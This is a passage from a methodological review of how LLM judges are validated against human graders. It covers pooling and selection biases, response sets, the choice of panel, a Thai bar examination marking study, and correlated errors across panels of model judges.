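Reporting 0.61 for the judge and 0.50 for the humans would make the judge look better than a person, although it is exactly as accurate as each of them. With a panel of three, a fairer human figure is 0.58, the correlation between one person's scores and the mean of the other two. The judge still has a small advantage because it is compared with the mean of three people. Leaving the person in the panel would favour the humans instead, raising their correlation to 0.82, because the person's own errors would also be in the panel mean.

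Even without pooling, an LLM judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other, as happened with some research reports and in HealthBench's grader check. In this example, a judge that made no errors would have a correlation of 0.71 with one human.

The same judge would correlate with the mean of three humans at only 0.87, because the humans' errors don't cancel out completely. Human disagreement therefore limits how well any judge can score. If two graders correlate at $r_1$, the limit for a panel of $k$ graders is

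$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}}$$

In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculated this limit for SummEval's three experts and compared it with the results of Qwen2.5 32B, an openly available model from 2024.

| Quality | One expert with the other two | Judge with all three | Limit for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
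| Faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Fluency | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The judge agreed with the experts about equally on coherence, faithfulness and relevance, but the experts' agreement with each other varied. They agreed almost perfectly on faithfulness, far more than the judge agreed with them. They agreed least on relevance, where the judge seems to match them. Correcting for the extra expert in the judge's panel would lower its relevance score from 0.59 to about 0.56, slightly below the human figure.

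These limits are probably too high. SummEval's experts scored the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. Their overall alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. If some experts moved towards a colleague's mistake, their errors were not independent, and the formula counts their shared mistakes as reliability.

### Separating clear answers from contested ones

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement separately for items people agree on and items they don't. They used SummEval to show how much an overall figure can hide the difference between the two. The table gives alpha among the experts, and between the experts' median rating and Mistral Large 2's rating.

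| Summaries | Coherence: experts | Coherence: judge | Relevance: experts | Relevance: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| All three experts gave the same score | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| All three experts gave different scores | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.32 |

Overall, the LLM judge appears almost as good as an expert, but it did much worse than the experts on summaries where they were unanimous and appeared better only where they disagreed.

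On items where human raters disagree, a judge that guesses at random can appear to agree with them better than they agree with each other. Suppose one person answers "yes" and another "no". Their agreement is zero, but a coin flip always matches one of them, so its average agreement with them is 50%. Elangovan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with random labels when most items were uncertain.

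The judge's low alpha on the unanimous summaries may partly reflect how rarely it used the ends of the scale. It almost never gave a 1 or a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of all summaries, and this mismatch lowers alpha. The judge was no worse at ranking the unanimous summaries than the most contested ones, since its rank correlation with the experts on coherence was slightly higher for the unanimous summaries (0.62 versus 0.57).

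A new expert would also score below 1.00 on the unanimous summaries. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. When three agree, a fourth would agree with them only 79% of the time. The panel's agreement is perfect because the summaries were selected for it, while a judge's answers played no part in the selection.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out human

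He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tried to correct for both pooling and selection. They held out each human grader in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others. They call this the matched human baseline because the person, like the judge, is compared with a pooled label.

They studied grades of short code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers write to describe a change), and the readability of code. The unfairness they measured could affect any grades that researchers pool, but their figures may not carry over to answers of several paragraphs.

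The table gives alpha for the best judge from each original study and for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The ranges for code summaries cover Java and Python.

| Quality | Humans with each other | Held-out human | Original judge | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary covers what the code does | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Summary is concise | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.45 | −0.01 to 0.44 |
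| Summary is fluent | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.22 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.37 |
| Message says what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| Message explains why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Code is readable | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.19 |

In the usual comparison, GPT-4 scored higher than the humans at judging whether a message explained why a change was made (0.75 to 0.69), and Mistral Large scored higher than them on readability (0.28 to 0.23). Both judges scored lower than the held-out humans. The original judges scored lower on every quality, although the difference for readability was not statistically significant.

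The newer models were no better overall, though they were given the prompts from the original studies and might have done better with prompts written for them. One system, in which several copies of a model discuss each grade, did well on readability, with an alpha of 0.52. It was significantly ahead of the held-out humans in one further check, but behind them on most other qualities.

When people graded how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, their grades for half of the messages differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. On these contested messages, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, while the humans' alpha with each other was 0.40. This gap fell from 0.23 to 0.06 when He and colleagues used the held-out humans, who scored 0.57. It fell further, to 0.03, when they used one group of people to find the contested messages and another to grade them.

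Even with the baseline matched, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out humans by 0.43 in both languages when judging whether contested code summaries covered what the code does. Each summary had only three graders, too few to select contested summaries with one group and grade them with another, so the researchers ran a control with humans alone. One grader acted as the judge, and disagreement between the other two determined which summaries counted as contested.

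On summaries selected because two people disagreed about them, a third person acting as the judge led those two in agreement by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led the same two people by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting summaries this way guarantees low agreement between the two people, so any third judge looks good by comparison. An advantage on contested answers is therefore poor evidence that a model judges them better than a person would.

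He and colleagues also propose a single score that is 0 for a random grader and 1 for a human. It compares the judge with each person instead of with a pooled label, and gives more weight to items on which people agree. If all five grades on a scale from 1 to 5 are equally common overall, an answer graded 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 gets no weight, because its graders differ from each other by 2.4 points on average, while a random grader would differ from them by only 1.84.

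This is reasonable for testing whether a judge gets clear cases right, but it removes the answers for which a correctness distribution is most useful. A judge could therefore get a perfect score even if it can't recognise when people disagree.

### Letting graders mark every defensible grade

Like pooling, making graders choose only one option loses information about disagreement, because a grader may think that two are defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) instead have graders give a "response set" of every option they consider reasonable.

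For example, suppose people and two LLM judges check 100 medical answers for completeness. They all rate 60 answers as clearly complete, but the people think the other 40 could reasonably count as complete or incomplete.

| | Humans | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clear answers | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| 40 borderline answers, one option allowed | Complete | Incomplete | Complete |
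| 40 borderline answers, every defensible option | Both | Both | Complete |

When only one option is allowed, judge B matches the humans on all 100 answers and judge A on only 60, so a researcher would choose judge B. But suppose the medical website wants to hold back any answer that a reasonable reader might consider incomplete. Judge A can identify all 40 of these answers, while judge B would let them all through. The judges differ in which options they consider defensible, and this difference isn't visible when each gives only one choice.

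Collecting more single choices can't solve this. If 60% of graders choose "complete", 60% may firmly believe the answer is complete and 40% that it is incomplete. Or all of them may think both are defensible, and 60% happened to choose "complete". Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices can reveal the response sets only if the instructions tell graders what to do when several options seem right. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option, defined to mean that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

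The tests covered nine commercial models on 11 grading tasks, including the coherence, relevance and faithfulness of summaries. Choosing a judge by the usual method could give results up to 31% worse than choosing it by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, one task was to judge whether comments were toxic. When graders could choose only one option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh, but Mistral Small was the best judge according to the response sets.

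These results show that the wrong choice can happen, but not how often. Guerdan and colleagues had the models mark every defensible option, but their human data came from existing datasets in which each grader made only one choice. They therefore varied their assumption about what share of the people who rejected a label would also have considered it defensible. When they assumed a share below roughly 20% to 30%, the best measure based on single choices did nearly as well as their own.

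Researchers can test that assumption without starting again. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of grade for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as collecting complete response sets. Marking several options may take graders more effort, but it would show whether two experts who graded a long answer differently would each have accepted the other's grade.

### The choice of panel

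Even if researchers correct for pooling, selection and forced choices, the result depends on which people they ask. This is easy to test with SummEval because five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries as the three experts, on the same four qualities and with the same instructions. Narayanan used one judge's scores and changed only the people they were compared with.

| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers | One crowdworker with the other four |
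|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same scores would make the judge look moderately good or useless, depending on the panel. Narayanan concludes that agreement is a property of the judge and the panel together, so researchers who report it should always say who was on the panel.

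Increasing the LLM judge's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The crowdworkers agreed with each other too well to have been answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so a weak judge can't explain the low correlation either.

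The usual correction for unreliable graders divides the judge's correlation by the limit that human disagreement sets. For coherence, that limit is 0.91 for the crowdworkers, so the correction raises the correlation only from 0.030 to 0.033. Graders can be reliable because they share a way of judging, even if it has little to do with the quality the researcher wants to measure.

Narayanan also checked whether each panel could tell the 16 summarising systems apart. Differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce. The article being summarised accounted for more of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, at 11% to 16%. Their scores would therefore be a poor guide for choosing the best system, however well the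 crowdworkers agreed with each other.

This doesn't prove that the experts' scores were right. The cause of the difference is also unknown, because the two groups followed different procedures: the experts saw each other's scores before their second round, while the crowdworkers scored once and anonymously. The evidence comes from one set of summaries and one family of judges. Repeating the test with long answers would require two separate panels to grade the same answers, and Narayanan found that few benchmarks publish such grades.

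## Whether LLM judges reproduce the range of expert opinion

An LLM judge can match a panel's average grade without showing how much the panel disagreed. Testing whether models can also reproduce the spread of expert grades requires several experts and several models to grade the same answers. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) did this with Thai bar examination essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*.

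### Three examiners and 26 models

Forty-two law students and eight LLMs answered three questions on partnership and company law. The three examiners had written the questions and official answers, and didn't know that any candidate was a model. All three independently marked the same 15 essays, five candidates' answers to each question. Twenty-six models then marked these essays. Every grader had the question, the official answer, the Bar Council's grading rules and the essay.

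The rules give 0 to 10 points, based on whether the conclusion matches the official answer and how good the reasoning is. An essay with the correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 if its reasoning is "unusable", 2 to 5 if "somewhat acceptable", 5 to 6 if "acceptable", 7 to 8 if "good" and 9 to 10 if "very good". The rules don't define these terms or cover essays that reach the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law.

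Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three main models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. For the ten essays on two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 in each group. For the five essays on the other question, it was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the models. The study's abstract describes the examiners as split on all five, but their marks split between 6–8 and 1–2 on only three.

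| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

### One contested essay

The question concerned a company whose shareholders had replaced its directors. The company had registered the change, but the government had not yet published it in the Royal Gazette when two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The issue was whether the seller could make the company pay. The official answer is yes, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acted in good faith.

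The candidate who wrote essay 1 also concluded that the company had to pay. The candidate argued that outsiders could not be expected to know about a change the Gazette had not published, and that buying appliances was within the company's purpose. This comes close to the good-faith argument, but the candidate never cited Section 1023/1.

Examiner A considered that omission decisive and gave the essay 1 point. Examiner B thought the section was implicit and gave it 7, and Examiner C gave it 8. The three main models all noted the omission but rated the reasoning "acceptable", so they gave the essay 5.5 or 6. These marks look accurate when compared with the examiners' average of 5.3, but each is at least a point away from every individual examiner's mark.

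The graders may have disagreed about more than the rule. On essay 2, Claude credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini noted that the candidate had not named the section. Examiner A complained that the essay reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route".

### How the other models marked the contested essays

Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified each model by its average mark for the three contested essays. They counted the 22 models that averaged 5 or more as agreeing with Examiners B and C, although only 16 of these averaged between 6 and 8. Three more models averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano was near Examiner A, giving two of the essays marks similar to A's but the third 5.5. Its marks for all 15 essays had a correlation of only 0.22 with A's, so no model consistently reproduced A's minority reading.

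How well a model did on the exam made little difference to the average grade it gave. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 when it took the exam and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but they gave the contested essays similar average grades of 6.0 and 6.5.

The researchers overstate agreement on the 12 other essays by calling it universal. The examiners' average marks for those essays ranged from 5.5 to 6.25, while the models' spanned at least 4.7 to 7.4. Some of the main models' agreement also came from shared materials. These models' alpha for all 15 essays fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading rules and to 0.47 without the official answer.

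### Whether the minority reading is one examiner's habit

Examiner A wasn't much harsher than B and C in general. A's average was less than a point below theirs on the 12 other essays, but more than five points below on the three contested ones. A therefore seems to have applied a particular standard to the question all three answer. Because they share that question and only A marked them down, they are closer to one disagreement than to three. Nobody asked A to mark them again or asked other examiners whether they would accept A's reading.

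How surprising the models' marks are depends on how many examiners share that reading. If a third of them do, and each model independently followed a randomly chosen examiner, about nine of the 26 models would side with A. If only 5% do, a panel of three would still include at least one such examiner 14% of the time, but only about one of the 26 models would be expected to side with A, which is roughly what happened. Three examiners are too few to show whether the models missed a common view or a rare one.

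The alphas are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the main models. These intervals account for the choice of essays but not the choice of examiners, which could matter more. Without Examiner A, the examiners' alpha rises to 0.76, almost the same as the models'.

### Human rights cases and the effect of high grades

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found a similar contrast. They had GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three models then compared assessments of 22 of these cases with the court's reasoning. The graders scored how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had dealt with each of four steps, such as whether the restriction on expression was lawful, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step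 was missing.

Agreement on comprehensiveness (alpha) was 0.41 among the models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) but only 0.09 among the students. The models' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are reliable but can't validly replace human graders.

The students' alpha makes them look more divided than they were, since their scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time. Most of the scores were high, so this is another case of the kappa paradox. When alpha uses squared differences, it is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers, so it can be low when most answers get similar scores, even if the students largely agree.

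| Answers graded | Variance in quality | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of good and bad | 2 | 2 / 2.5 = 0.80 |
| Nearly all good | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.09 |

The students disagree about each answer by the same amount in both rows, but the answers in the second row barely differ in quality, so the students have little to agree on.

The students' low agreement with each other also limits how well any judge could match their average. If we treat 0.09 as the correlation between two students, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.48 with the average of three. GPT-5.5 reached about two-thirds of that limit and Claude about one-third, so the weak correlations are partly due to the students' disagreement.

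The models agreed with each other more closely than the students did, but not on conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the models and 0.11 among the students. Both groups ranked the three prompts used with GPT-5.4 in the same order, so the models could still have been used to choose the best prompt.

### Agreement between models and agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models share ways of grading with each other that they don't share with people. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, graded 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of individual graders, so no grader has the advantage of being compared with a group's average grade.

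| Quality | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Absence of invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

If the models graded like additional people, the three columns would be about equal. In the first two rows, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was about 60% as strong. The gap was much smaller for requirements that a grader could check. Combining several models' scores didn't solve the problem, because the average moved towards what the models had in common. The models also used a narrower range of scores than people did, with standard deviations 22% to 31% smaller.

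Shared errors can be especially harmful when a judge checks facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, which made weaker models look more accurate than they were.

### Repeated runs and score probabilities

Running a model several times, the easiest way to get a spread of grades from it, would have added little variation in the Thai study. When the researchers ran the three main models three more times at a temperature of zero, the standard deviation of a model's marks for the same essay averaged 0.39 points or less, whereas examiners A and B differed by 6 points on essay 1.

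Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried higher temperatures on a different task in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. Four models labelled the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, ten times at each of four temperatures. The gap between the models' labels and people's, measured from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), averaged between 0.45 and 0.59, depending on the model. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the gap only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 0.547 to 0.454 for the small model Qwen3 8B. How much a model's labels varied also correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with how much people disagreed.

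Some of the gap comes from having only three to five people label each comment, since another group would have chosen somewhat different labels. But a small model trained on people's labels had a gap of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47, so the other models could have come closer.

A researcher can avoid repeated runs by reading the probability the model assigns to each possible score. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared these probabilities with individual people's ratings on 14 tasks. The table shows the distance between the two distributions for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0 (identical) to 0.83 (no overlap).

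| Method | Coherence of summaries | Relevance of summaries | Average of 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Best method of adjusting the probabilities | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The last row is Lyu and colleagues' own method. Both kinds of adjustment must learn from individual human ratings, so they still need human graders, though fewer. An adjustment can also reduce the distance just by learning how common each score is overall, so the improvement doesn't prove that the adjusted judge can tell which summaries will divide people. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes retraining the judge itself on people's ratings. This gave a still closer match in Lyu and colleagues' tests, but it requires changing far more of the model.

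These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) could fairly compare them with confidence stated in words for only one recent model family, GPT, where stated confidence worked better.

### Asking for a distribution or a viewpoint

A user can also ask the model how a group of people would answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) does this with opinion surveys, asking the model what percentage of people would choose each option. It cites earlier work in which such percentages matched people's answers better than token probabilities, which tend to be too concentrated on a few options. According to *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), models are also more accurate when they describe the spread of opinion than when they role-play individual people to reproduce it.

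This approach seems worth testing on essays like the Thai ones. The main models detected that essay 1 didn't cite Section 1023/1, so they might have predicted that some examiners would consider the omission decisive. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked only for each model's own mark, and opinion surveys are too different from legal essays to show whether the approach would work for grading them.

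Prompts that assign a viewpoint have had mixed results. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites earlier research in which personal characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in people's labels, and other research in which models assigned a persona gave political opinions that varied much less than those of the real population. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) reports that adding characteristics such as gender and political orientation to prompts made models' judgements of urban scenes more stable but didn't produce fine-grained variation.

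Characteristics like these are unlikely to explain why two examiners interpret a grading rule differently. A better prompt might tell one copy of the judge that omitting the decisive section makes the reasoning unusable, and tell another that the omission should lose only a few points. These prompts would probably produce both kinds of mark, but their writer would have to know about the disagreement already, and would still need examiners' marks to find out how common each view is.

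### Panels of different models

A panel of models from different companies should produce more varied grades if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled. Kohli counted a model's label as an error if it differed from the one most people had chosen. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, their votes are worth this many independent votes:

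$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step lowered the equivalent number to 1.9. The strongest correlation was between models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

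All nine models made an error on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Some of these were not clear mistakes. Thirty-six were in the third of pairs with the most human disagreement, and across all 51, an average of 35% of people had chosen the same label as the panel. So a panel of models can also agree on a minority reading, unlike in the Thai study.

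Kohli also compared the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of people's labels, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance rose from 0.19 for the one-third of pairs that people agreed on most to 0.35 for the one-third they agreed on least. Some of this distance is unavoidable with nine votes. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three labels, nine randomly chosen people would differ from that split by about 0.18 on average. Correlated errors probably explain much of the rest. The task is simpler than grading a long answer, so the panel might be worth more or fewer votes when grading long answers.

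Disagreement among models still partly predicts disagreement among people. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between the two was 0.30. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports that models were uncertain about the same aspects of legal philosophy that divided human annotators. When most of the models differed from an annotator, they had usually answered "unknown" or "hard to say" where the annotator had taken a side. Models may therefore be more useful for finding answers that need several experts than for grading those answers in the experts' place.

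### When the majority reading is enough

Many users don't need a judge to reproduce minority views. A developer may only want to know whether most lawyers would accept a chatbot's answer, and a court or exam board may already have chosen one interpretation. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators, suits these purposes. In simulations where two groups of annotators disagreed, judges that followed the larger group usually passed, and those that followed the smaller group rarely did. For researchers who want a judge to represent each view, *AltRA-Test* recommends other versions of the test, because choosing a judge by its agreement with a pooled label also favours the majority.

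The majority reading is less useful to someone whose result depends on one examiner. Suppose a student practises for the bar examination with an LLM judge, gets 6 points for the essay on refrigerators, and needs 5 to pass. Examiners B and C would also pass the essay, but Examiner A would give it 1 point. The student would benefit from knowing that some examiners, though not most, treat the failure to cite Section 1023/1 as decisive, because adding the citation would be easy.

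The Bar Council could also settle the matter by adding a rule for answers that reach the correct conclusion but omit the decisive section. If the rule limited the penalty to a few points, a mark of 1 for that omission alone would be an error, and an LLM judge would no longer need to reproduce it.
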